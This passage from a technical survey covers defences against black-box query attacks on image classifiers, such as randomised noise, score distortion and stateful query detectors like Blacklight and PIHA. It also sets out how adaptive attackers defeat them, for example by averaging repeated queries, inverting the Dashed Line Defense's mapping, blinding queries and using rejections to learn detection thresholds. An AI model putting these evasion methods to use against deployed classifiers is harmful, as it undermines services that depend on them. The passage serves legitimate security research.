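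Their theorem splits the network into an early part, which computes the features, and a late part, which turns them into scores. The attacker tries a random change with variance $\mu$ per pixel value, and the defender adds noise with variance $\nu$ to each feature. The attacker wants to reduce the margin, which is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. Let $s_{\text{pixel}}$ and $s_{\text{feature}}$ be the lengths of the margin's gradients with respect to the pixels and the features, which measure how sensitive it is to each. The chance that the attacker makes the wrong decision rises with

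$$\arctan\!\left(-R^{-1/2}\right),\qquad R=\frac{2\nu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{s_{\text{feature}}^2}{s_{\text{pixel}}^2}.$$

The noise works best when it is large compared with the attacker's change and when the margin is more sensitive to the features than to the pixels. $R$ is the variance that the noise adds to a comparison, divided by the variance that the attacker's change produces. If the network is close to linear over such small changes, the chance of a wrong decision is $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{R}$. This is 25% when $R=1$ and 47% when $R=100$, and it never exceeds 50%. Averaging $M$ answers divides $\nu$, and therefore $R$, by $M$, the same square rule as before.

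Nguyen and colleagues took one gradient step towards an adversarial example and found that the second ratio went up, so the noise should become more effective as the attack proceeds. They also calculated that deeper layers can take more disruptive noise than the input for the same loss of accuracy. The measured advantage of feature noise over input noise depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, each kind of noise lowered the clean accuracy of VGG19 from 96.3% to 94.9%. After 10,000 queries of the Square Attack, its robust accuracy was 27.1% with input noise and 58.4% with feature noise, against 0.1% with no defence. For DeiT, a vision transformer, the two kinds of noise gave almost equal figures, at 67.6% and 67.9%.

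The randomness doesn't have to come from added noise. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, so a defender could leave out a few patches at random for each query. The same arithmetic applies, because the defense depends on how much the score varies between two answers to the same image, compared with the change the attacker is trying to measure. Leaving out patches may also shift the average score, whereas Nguyen's team assume their noise does not.

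Repeating queries greatly weakened the noise defences. In the VGG19 test, an attacker who sent each image ten times, within the same total of 10,000 queries, cut robust accuracy from 58.4% to 23.1% with feature noise and from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise. The attacker took a tenth as many steps but chose them much better by averaging the answers. Averaging helped the attacker even with 1,000 queries in total. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with feature noise, robust accuracy was 54.5% without repeats, 45.1% with five and 37.3% with ten.

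Averaging over repeated queries weakened NES instead. Against input noise on VGG19, ten repeats raised robust accuracy from 58.0% to 78.8% with the same 10,000 queries. NES already averages over many random directions, so a query in a new direction both reduces the noise and adds information about the gradient, while repeating an old direction only reduces the noise. A defender who tested averaging only with NES would wrongly conclude that it doesn't help attackers.

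Larger changes helped the Square Attack too. Against a vision transformer with feature noise on CIFAR-10, raising the attack's square-size setting from 0.05 to 0.3 reduced robust accuracy from 63.9% to 51.9%.

The most encouraging result came from combining noise with adversarial training. On a small CIFAR-10 network under 1,000 queries of the Square Attack, adversarial training alone kept 32.5% accuracy, feature noise alone 37.6%, and the two together 77.8%. The signal-to-noise rule suggests that this is because adversarial training makes scores change less as the image changes, so the same noise hides more of the signal. Nguyen's team give no figure for this combination against an attacker who repeats queries.

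### Noise in the scores

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and alter the scores it returns. The simplest method adds Gaussian noise to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by one random number $m$, drawn again for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. Since $m$ is positive, the order of the classes stays the same and the model loses no accuracy.

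The ratio between the probabilities of two classes becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

If a model with two classes is 60% sure of its answer, the customer may see any confidence from 55% to 98%. About 95% of the random factors drawn are above 1 and so exaggerate the confidence. The average effect on CIFAR-10 was small because the network was already very confident about most images. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. If the factors ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, the service would nearly always report the 60% confidence as practically 100%. A service that accepts this much distortion would lose little by returning only the label.

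With 10,000 queries, the ordinary Square Attack had a 100% success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without scaling. Scaling lowered the rate to 60% with the narrow range and 43% with the widest one. Dashtbani and colleagues then let the attacker average over repeated queries. The table shows the attack's success rate on the same network at $\epsilon=0.05$, by number of repeats.

| Defence | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
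|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 100 | 36.0% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 63.9% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
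| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

With 1, 5 and 10 repeats, the attack ran for 1,000 steps on 2,000 images, using 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries respectively. The results for 25 or more repeats come from a separate run on 1,000 images, whose query limit is unclear. Dashtbani's team give 10,000 queries as their general limit, but they also equate 10,000 queries at 100 repeats with 500 steps, when that many queries would allow only 100. A fixed limit would explain why success against input noise falls after 25 repeats, since more repeats would leave the attacker with too few steps.

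Random scaling does better than the other noise defences throughout, but attack success against it roughly doubles as the number of repeats rises from one to 100. The increase between 10 and 25 repeats is especially large for the widest range, so averaging would have seemed to hardly help in a test that stopped at 10.

In their test with the widest range, the ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 44.5% of images after 1,000 queries and on no more after 5,000. The attack may have got stuck, though they take the flat curve as a sign of genuine robustness. The Square Attack stores the lowest margin it has seen and accepts only changes that lower it further. One unusually small $m$ makes an image look almost misclassified, and hardly any later answer can then give a lower margin. If this is what happened, an attacker could free the attack by querying the current image again at each step.

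An attacker may also be able to get around the scaling without averaging. The same $m$ multiplies every logit, so the ratio of two gaps between logits does not change. If the correct class leads the second class by 2 and the third by 5, then $m=3$ turns these leads into 6 and 15, and the ratio is 0.4 either way. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the correct class loses its lead. Every query of the same image gives the same ratio, so an attacker could try to minimise it. The ratio also falls when the third class drops further behind, so the attack might need some tuning. The attack works on logits, which Dashtbani's team assume the attacker receives, and on the logarithms of probabilities unless a large $m$ has rounded the probabilities to 0 and 1. Their adaptive tests cover only averaging, so the table probably overstates how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows the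 design.

### Distorting the scores without randomness

Defences that reshape the scores by a fixed rule give the same answer every time, so attackers gain nothing by averaging repeated answers. An early example, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA, 2022), divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the slope inside each one, so the reported margin rises when the attacker reduces the true margin. Attackers who know this can look for changes that raise the reported margin. In a later version, the reported margin follows a curve that rises in some places and falls in others.

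Two teams broke the wavy version with almost the same attack, which switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it stops making progress. Dashtbani's team used it to raise the attack success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used their version to reduce a RegNet-Y network's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

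Fu and colleagues designed their own defence to block movement in both directions. They divide the margin into intervals of length $\tau$ and each interval into narrow stripes. In half of the stripes the reported margin lies on an upper line, which falls as the true margin falls, and in the other half it lies on a lower line, which rises as the true margin falls. With their settings, $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$ (the height at which the two lines meet, as a share of the interval), a true margin near 9 is reported as roughly 9.9 or 6.9, depending on the stripe. An attacker who sees 6.9 and then finds a better image, with a true margin near 8, sees about 7.2 or 9.2. Both look worse than 6.9, so the attacker rejects the better image.

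Fu's team proved that the standard attack has an exponentially small chance of succeeding against a random version of this rule if each step changes the margin only slightly and the attack starts with a margin of at least $\tau$. If no step could change the margin by more than 0.5, the chance would be at most one in 2,000. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images with 2,500 queries each, the Square Attack succeeded on about 30% of images against the random version of a defended WideResNet-50, so the proof's conditions evidently often fail in practice.

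They advise against deploying the random version, because an attacker can repeat a query until both possible answers appear and then use only the larger one. When the two answers are equally likely, this takes an average of three queries, one for the first answer and two more for the other, not the five they report.

The deterministic version kept 72.3% accuracy on the same network against the standard attack and 71.9% against the attack that switches direction. Its worst result was 60.9%, against an attack that sometimes accepts changes that look worse. That attack is a poor test of the defense because it left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack reduced it to 1.6%.

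A much better attack seems to follow from the definition of the defence. Within each interval, the lower line only produces values below $h\tau$ and the upper line only values above it, so the reported margin reveals which line produced it. For a reported margin $r$ in an interval that starts at $b=\tau\lfloor r/\tau\rfloor$, the true margin is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases} b+\dfrac{r-b-h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } r-b\ge h\tau,\\[2ex] b+\tau-\dfrac{r-b}{h} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

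A report of 6.9 therefore means 9, and a report of 9.2 means 8. The attacker needs one query per image and doesn't need to know where the stripes are. Fu's team did not test this attack. A defender could try to keep $\tau$ and $h$ secret, but an attacker could probably find them by changing an image gradually and looking for the values that make the recovered margin change smoothly.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose a fixed rule that is harder to undo because it depends on the network's gradients. For each query, the defender computes how the logits respond to the pixels. An optimiser then searches for new probabilities whose apparent gradient points away from the true one, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change to the probabilities. Their theory uses random switching between true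 and altered scores, but the actual defence always returns the altered ones and takes about 15% more computing time per query.

If the angle between the true and the apparent gradient is $\theta$, a small random step appears to have the wrong effect with probability of about $\theta/\pi$. Javeri and colleagues measured an average angle of 25 to 28 degrees during a Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, which implies wrong decisions about 15% of the time. An attacker who followed a gradient 28 degrees off course would still make 88% of the normal progress per step. The angle has to exceed 90 degrees to send the attacker the wrong way, but the average angles they report for individual ImageNet images range from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees.

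The measured protection is stronger than these angles suggest. With 1,000 queries, the Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% for random scaling in the same tests. The successful attacks took 11 queries on average, so most attacks either succeeded almost immediately or failed. The failed attacks seem more likely to have got stuck than to have been moving slowly in a slightly wrong direction, and attackers can often find a way to get a stuck attack moving again.

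Their adaptive tests on an ImageNet vision transformer are inconclusive. Averaging ten repeats gave a success rate of 24.0%, and switching direction gave 30.1%. The ordinary Square Attack had reached 33.8% on the same kind of network, so neither adaptation seems to have helped. Averaging could not have helped because all ten answers are identical.

### Accuracy and label-only attacks

Noise in the input, features or logits sometimes changes the predicted label, which lowers accuracy but can also confuse label-only attacks. Defences that always preserve the label don't reduce accuracy, but they have no effect on label-only attacks. The accuracy ranges for the three kinds of noise come from Dashtbani's tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the range for AAA comes from Javeri's.

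| Defence | Random | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Can hinder label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Yes | 0.1 to 4.0 | Yes |
| Feature noise | Yes | 0.2 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Logit noise | Yes | 0.3 to 2.2 | Only when it changes the label |
| Random Logit Scaling | Yes | 0 | No |
| AAA, wavy version | No | 0 to 0.3 | No |
| Dashed Line Defense | No | 0 | No |
| Gradient Confusion | No | 0 | No |

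Dashtbani's team accept this limitation on the grounds that label-only attacks need many more queries. HopSkipJumpAttack and its successors have reduced that number considerably, which weakens this argument. Nguyen's team found that RayS, a label-only attack, did more damage than the score-based attacks they tried, both with and without defences.

SignFlip, another label-only attack, reduced an undefended VGG19 to 6.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 86.0% with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise. Each kind of noise lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. With AAA, accuracy under attack was 5.7%, no better than with no defence. Noise helps because label-only attacks work close to the decision boundary, where a small random shift in the scores can flip the label.

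An attacker can respond by sending the same image repeatedly and taking a majority vote. If each label is right 60% of the time, a vote over about 100 queries is right 98% of the time. Nguyen's tests with repeated queries cover only score-based attacks, so the 86.0% and 76.5% apply to an attacker who accepts each label after one query.

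## Detecting attacks by the similarity of queries

Repeating queries to average out noise makes an attacker easier to catch with stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. The detector only has to detect that someone keeps submitting almost the same picture. It doesn't have to determine whether any single picture is adversarial, which earlier detectors had mostly failed to do. As far as Chen and colleagues knew, their 2019 detector was the first to use this approach against adversarial examples.

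### Measuring how alike two images are

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Adding 0.05 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 2.77 in $\ell_2$ distance, although a person would see only a slightly brighter picture. A small shift or rotation can change the distance a lot too. Storing every customer's pictures in full would also take a lot of space and create a privacy problem.

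Chen and colleagues therefore used a similarity encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get nearby codes. They started with a small network that already classified CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer, and trained it further on pairs of images with a contrastive loss:

$$L=\|e_i-e_p\|_2^2+\max\!\big(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the codes of an image and an altered copy of it, which may be rotated, shifted, cropped, brighter or noisier. The codes $e_j$ and $e_n$ belong to two different images. The first term pulls the codes of the matching pair together. The second pushes the codes of the different images apart until the distance between them is $m=\sqrt{10}$, and then has no further effect. Without the second term, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same code.

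The detector stores the codes of each account's queries. For each new query, it finds the 50 nearest codes from the same account, averages their distances from the new query's code, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. Chen's team set the threshold so that if all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images arrived in random order, 0.1% of them would trigger an alarm.

Using more neighbours lets the defender set a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread the queries further apart. This benefit levels off at about 50 neighbours. But the detector cannot raise an alarm until it has as many earlier queries as the chosen number of neighbours, so each extra neighbour gives the attacker one more query before detection is possible.

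After an alarm, the service closes the account and clears its stored codes. The attacker then has to open another, so the main measure of the defence is how many accounts an attacker uses up for each adversarial example.

### One detection per 51 queries

Chen's team first tested two targeted, label-only attacks that were not designed to evade detection, using CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=0.05$. NES took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks always succeeded eventually because the test let the attacker continue after each detection.

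These figures work out at one detection per 51 queries for both attacks, which is the most the scheme allows. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, applied the same detector to attackers who make someone else's model perform a different task, and they spelled out the limit. If the detector needs $k$ earlier queries and clears its store after each alarm, then $Q$ queries can produce at most

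$$D\le\left\lfloor\frac{Q}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

detections. With $k=50$, that is one in 51.

The detector therefore caught both attacks as quickly as it could. Because of the limit, though, the number of detections depends mostly on how many queries an attack takes. NES triggered 22 times as many detections as the Boundary Attack because it sent 22 times as many queries. An attack that needs only 1,000 queries can trigger at most 19 detections, so the defence gets weaker as attacks need fewer queries.

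In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues ran six attacks against the 2019 detector, opening a new account after each ban. The attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images and used between 2 and 21 accounts on average. The Square Attack needed two accounts, and SurFree, a label-only attack, needed three.

### Hiding the resemblance

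Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own detector. In query blinding, the attacker alters each image before sending it, so that the queries look less alike to the detector but the model's answers remain useful. The name comes from blind signatures, a cryptographic method for getting a document signed without revealing its contents. Chen's team tried simple changes to brightness or contrast, among others, and also trained an autoencoder to produce versions of an image that differ widely in their pixels but keep the same label.

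The table shows results for the stronger alterations. The last column is for a simpler detector that measures pixel distance instead of using the encoder.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection | Queries per detection, pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, brightness | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 | 408 |
| NES, pixel scaling | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 51 | 292 |
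| NES, contrast | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 51 | 225 |
| NES, autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 | 1,117 |
| Boundary Attack, brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 | – |
| Boundary Attack, autoencoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 | – |

The encoder still detected the attack at the maximum rate after the simple alterations, which would have hidden it fairly well from a detector that used pixel distance. The encoder had an advantage because it had trained on the same kinds of alteration. The autoencoder produced changes that the encoder had not seen in training, and these cut the detection rate by almost two thirds.

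With milder alterations, the encoder was no better than pixel distance, and both detectors caught the attacks at close to the maximum rate. The most successful of these attacks, NES with brightness changes, still triggered only 264 detections, compared with 6,377 for ordinary NES. Most of that drop came from settings that made NES send far fewer queries, which also lowered its success rate to 55%.

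An attacker could also avoid alarms by waiting for the service to discard old queries. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise trigger 97 detections takes more than a year. If it instead keeps the last 10,000 queries from each account, the attacker has to pay for enough unrelated queries to push the old ones out. Chen's team put the cost at about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with $20 without the defence. Both estimates are proportional to the number of detections, so an attack that would otherwise trigger only two would take about eight days or cost about $30.

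### Blacklight

In 2022, Li, Shan and colleagues argued in *Blacklight* that detectors should not track accounts, because attackers can open new ones cheaply. In one of their examples, an attack took 328 queries and moved to a new account after each ban. The 2019 detector stopped six queries and answered the other 322, enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who knows the limit can also avoid alarms entirely by sending 30 queries from each account. Banning accounts also means that a single false alarm can lock an honest customer out of the service.

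Blacklight compares each query with those of all users and rejects individual queries instead of closing accounts. The 2019 detector would be too slow for this because it compares each new query with every stored one. Li's team measured 12 seconds per query with a million stored CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier. Blacklight avoids these comparisons by giving each image a short fingerprint that it can look up directly.

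1. It adds a secret random image, the salt, to the query and rounds every value down to a coarse level. For a pixel value $x$ with salt $s$ and level width $q=50$, the result is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{(x+s)\bmod 255}{q}\right\rfloor.$$

2. It lays all the rounded values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 of these overlapping windows. For ImageNet, the windows are 50 values long.
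3. It applies a cryptographic hash to each window. Identical windows give the same number, but a change to even one value gives a completely different one.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint. Since the hashes are effectively random, this amounts to sampling 50 windows, but two nearly identical images give nearly the same sample.
5. It looks up these hashes in a store that covers all users. If an earlier fingerprint shares more than 25 of them, Blacklight rejects the query. Otherwise the original image goes to the classifier.

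A pixel value that changes by $\delta$ brightness steps has a probability of about $|\delta|/50$ of moving to another level. The noise in a typical NES query averages 0.2 steps, so about 0.4% of the values change level. A window of 20 values then stays the same with probability $0.996^{20}$, or 92%, and about 46 of the fingerprint's 50 hashes should match. If 3.4% of the values change level, only half the windows stay the same and the number of matching hashes falls to the limit. Blacklight therefore recognises near-exact copies, while the 2019 encoder is meant to recognise anything that looks like the same picture.

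Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on four image datasets, and Blacklight detected every attack. It usually needed between two and eight queries to do so, but needed between 18 and 42 for the Boundary Attack. It flagged over 96% of the queries in each of the other attacks, whereas the account-based detector flagged about 2%. An attack can only make progress with queries that the service answers, and when Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

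A million fingerprints fit in about 2 gigabytes, and checking a CIFAR-10 query against a million others took 4 to 8 milliseconds. The service has to clear the store every day or two to limit its size. Li's team calculated that an attacker who waited for a daily reset after each rejection would need about three years to complete an attack.

### PIHA's coarser fingerprint

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) also uses a shared store and rejects similar queries, but it does so with a perceptual hash, a fingerprint meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. PIHA first blurs the image a little to remove fine noise. In the version that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes, it then keeps only the hue of each pixel, adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and records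 how each block compares with its neighbours.

Fine noise tends to cancel out within a block, so PIHA's fingerprint can survive changes that would alter many of Blacklight's windows. However, in tests by Feng and colleagues, the ordinary Square Attack never succeeded against Blacklight but succeeded against PIHA on 29% of CIFAR-10 images. The successful attacks took only three queries on average, so PIHA had few queries to compare.

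### How many alarms are false

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a million harmless queries would produce 1,000 false alarms. How far the defender can trust an alarm depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of all queries comes from attackers, the detector flags a share $d$ of those, and its false positive rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

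Suppose one attacker sends 1,000 queries on a day with a million harmless ones. A detector that flags 97% of the attacker's queries raises 970 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about half its alarms are real. With the same number of false alarms, the account-based detector raises at most 19 real ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are then real, and someone checking them by hand would have to look at more than 50, on average, to find a real one. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation, which would mean 300,000 false alarms a day at the same rate.

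The harm from a false alarm depends on how the service responds. If each image has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a customer who sends 1,000 images has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Blacklight withholds the answer to the flagged image, while the 2019 scheme closes the customer's account.

The false positive rate also rises with the number of earlier queries the detector has stored, because a new query is more likely to resemble one of them. Chen's 0.1% is for a history of up to 50,000 images, so an account with a short history should trigger fewer false alarms. Blacklight stayed below 0.1% in its main tests, but reached 0.37% when Li's team sent it a million ImageNet images without clearing the stored queries.

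Li's team then downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 keywords. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of them on average, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". But the team had first removed exact duplicates, about 1,000 per keyword. Customers of a real service send duplicates too, and Blacklight would flag the second copy because the fingerprints are identical. Counting the duplicates would bring the average to about 1.7%.

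Video is particularly hard because successive frames from a fixed camera show the same scene with slight movement and a little noise, much like the queries in an attack. Li's team tested Blacklight on more than half a million frames from face videos, again after removing exact duplicates. It flagged 1.74% of them, or about 9,600 frames. With the duplicates included, it would be about 7%. Dhash, an existing perceptual hash for finding altered copies of a picture, flagged 67% of the frames.

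Blacklight does better on video because small differences between frames are enough to change a frame's fingerprint. Chen and colleagues did not test their detector on video, but it would probably do badly because its encoder learned to ignore small shifts, rotations and changes in brightness, which are the main differences between neighbouring frames. A camera sending 25 frames a second would send the 51 images needed for an alarm in about two seconds. Exempting customers who send video would not solve the problem, because an attacker could claim to be one of them.

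### The trade-off between detection and false positives

Hooda and colleagues studied how much a detector can catch at a given false positive rate. They began with a simplified model in which the detector rounds each of an image's $d$ values to the nearest whole number. It flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. In this model, natural images lie close to widely separated whole-number points, and the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each value.

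The detector misses the noisy copy if even one value rounds differently. An image at the exact centre of its cell is the hardest to push out, so it gives the defender's best case. The detection rate $\alpha^{det}$ and the false positive rate $\alpha^{fp}$, which here means the chance that a natural image rounds to the wrong point, must then satisfy

$$\alpha^{det}\le 1-\Big[1-\big(2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta})-1\big)^d\Big]\,(1-\alpha^{fp}),$$

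where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The square bracket is the chance that at least one value changes. The published theorem has $(2-2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}))^d$ in its place, which is the chance that every value changes. That version is still true, but for an image with thousands of values it says only that the detection rate cannot exceed 100%.

With the corrected formula, the limit on detection depends strongly on the amount of noise. For 3,072 values and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 99.8% when $\beta=0.1$ and 7% when $\beta=0.15$. Accepting ten times as many false positives at $\beta=0.15$ raises the limit only to 8%. A real detector tolerates more differences than this model does. Blacklight, for example, allows half of the hashes to differ.

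Their second theorem covers any detector that flags a query when its features lie within a distance $\tau$ of an earlier query's features. It assumes that the distance between the features of two images is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the images themselves. Let $M_{\mathcal D}$ be the average distance between two natural images, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's noise. The theorem is equivalent to

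$$\alpha^{det}\le P\!\left(\|\delta\|\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M_{\mathcal D}}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right).$$

If $\tau$ were much larger than the typical distance between the features of natural images, the detector would flag many harmless pairs. Keeping the false positive rate low therefore limits $\tau$, and a query escapes detection if noise moves it beyond that limit.

The upper limit this theorem gives is usually too high to predict how a detector will perform. In the attacks that Li and colleagues measured, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than unrelated natural images. At those distances the limit is practically 100%. The theorem's false positive rate also applies to a single pair of images, whereas a real detector compares each query with every stored image. With a million stored images, a false positive rate of 0.1% per query requires a rate of roughly one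 in a billion per pair.

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on samples of up to a million images, varying the detection threshold and the amount of noise the attacker added. Catching more of the noisy copies always meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as the noise increased. PIHA could detect more than Blacklight on small images, but both did badly on ImageNet once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01.

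More noise also makes it harder for the attacker to learn from the answers. Li and colleagues relied on this when they tested adaptive attacks on Blacklight. Attackers who worked out Blacklight's settings succeeded up to 25% of the time without the secret salt, but none succeeded with it, even when Li's team gave them the settings. Attackers facing the salted version could get queries past the detector only by changing the images so much that the answers no longer helped them.

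### What a rejection reveals

If rejections are visible, an attacker can see which queries the detector rejects as too similar to earlier ones and which it accepts. The attacker can use these responses to estimate the similarity threshold.

Chen and colleagues considered this kind of leak in 2019. They kept the encoder secret and calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits of information from each banned account. Reconstructing the encoder at that rate would probably take thousands of accounts. But an attacker may need only a rough idea of how different the queries have to be, which is much easier to learn.

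Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that this leak was enough to defeat the existing detectors. They adapted six attacks to take account of rejections and tested them against Blacklight, PIHA and a malware detector, as well as Chen's detector. For the strongest attacks, success rates rose from close to 0% to almost 100%. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the adaptive version of NES succeeded on 99% of images and took 1,540 queries on average, compared with about 900 without a detector. On a commercial service, the extra queries would cost less than a dollar for this attack and about $18 in the most expensive case, a targeted label-only attack on ImageNet.

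Even without adaptation, the SurFree attack succeeded 91% of the time against the malware detector. Blacklight shows the effect of adaptation most clearly, since it stopped every ordinary attack in the same tests but failed against adaptive versions of them. Its secret salt did not help, because the adaptive attacks did not depend on knowing its settings.

Making Blacklight's threshold stricter helped only a little. When Feng's team lowered the number of matching hashes needed to flag a query from 25 to 15, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When the team ran Blacklight and PIHA together, the best attack still succeeded on 95% of images. Decoy answers would hide the alarms from attackers, but attackers might learn to recognise the decoys.

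The designers of several newer detectors claimed to have reduced the success rate of these adaptive attacks to 0%. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three of these detectors in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found all three still vulnerable. Two look for patterns across a sequence of queries. The third, AdvQDet, compares images through an encoder, as the 2019 detector did, but its encoder is much larger and was trained on adversarial examples. An attack designed to avoid detection succeeded on 39% of images at $\epsilon=0.05$, the budget AdvQDet's designers used in their own tests.

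That figure measures success over repeated attempts from new starting points. Ali and colleagues consider this test realistic because a service with limited memory must clear its stored queries from time to time, and the attacker can then try again. They also point out that AdvQDet's designers had not reported a false positive rate. After an alarm, AdvQDet returns the stored answer to the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm could give an honest customer the answer to someone else's image.

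## Detecting attacks by patterns across a sequence of queries

Blacklight only checks whether each new image resembles an earlier one, so it would raise much the same alarms if an attacker's queries arrived in a different order. The order contains extra information because an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. The images therefore tend to follow a pattern, such as a burst of probes around one point, then a step, then another burst. Most customers choose their next image without regard to how the classifier labeled the last one. In 2019, Chen and colleagues set out to test whether the sequence of queries in an attack differs from harmless use, but their detector only measured distances between images, not their order.

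Adaptive attacks evade similarity detectors by making their queries just different enough to avoid being flagged. They still have to probe around a point and choose later queries based on the model's answers, and a detector that looks for this behaviour might catch them. Such a detector might also be better than similarity alone at distinguishing an attack from a fixed camera's frames, which resemble each other.

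### The LSTM proposal

Rajagopal and Nirmala wanted their LSTM to recognise the fast gradient sign method, but an attacker runs that method on their own machine, so it produces no sequence of queries. An LSTM could instead detect attacks that estimate the gradient through queries, but someone would have to train it on recorded attacks, which the proposal does not include. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a network given raw pictures could easily learn what the training pictures show instead of how an attacker changes them. Published tests of recurrent networks or transformers for this purpose are hard to find. Other researchers have reduced the sequence to a graph, a histogram or a series of scores, and then applied a small classifier or a statistical test.

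### Adding up weak similarities

Blacklight and PIHA flag a query based on its similarity to the closest earlier query, so an attacker who finds the threshold can avoid detection by keeping every pair of queries less similar than that. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the weak similarities across a whole attack.

1. The detector computes a fingerprint for each query, normally with PIHA's method, and links the query to the most similar earlier one. The strength of the link is the share of hash values that the two have in common. Very weak matches get no link. The cut-off is the 90th percentile of the similarities among about 1,000 harmless starter images.
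2. Linked queries form a graph, and the graph's anomaly score is the sum of its link strengths.
3. Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers, picks out graphs with unusually high scores. It measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average. With 20 graphs and the 1% significance level that the detector uses, the highest score must be at least 2.88 standard deviations above.
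4. A small neural network examines the shape of each suspicious graph that has more than 15 queries, and decides whether it is an attack.

The detector sums the similarity scores of linked queries because an average could rank two nearly identical holiday photographs as more suspicious than a long attack. Suppose an adaptive attacker sends 200 queries, and each one after the first shares only 10% of its hash values with its closest predecessor. The 199 links add up to 19.9. The two photographs might share 95% of their hash values, but they have only one link, so their total is 0.95.

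The shape that similar queries form also helps distinguish attacks from harmless use. Probes around one image form a star, and each step of the attack starts a new star joined to the previous one. Harmless pictures that happen to look alike form smaller, scattered groups. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the network that checks the shape, the false positive rate in one set of tests rose from 0% to 5.3%, so a high score alone is not a reliable sign of an attack.

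In tests of six ordinary attacks on four datasets, with attack queries making up 1% of the stream, the detector caught 96% of the attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. Its false positive rate was 0.04%. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, while the other two needed five. The adaptive attacks that had defeated earlier detectors in 2023 had an average success rate of 4.1% against it, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA.

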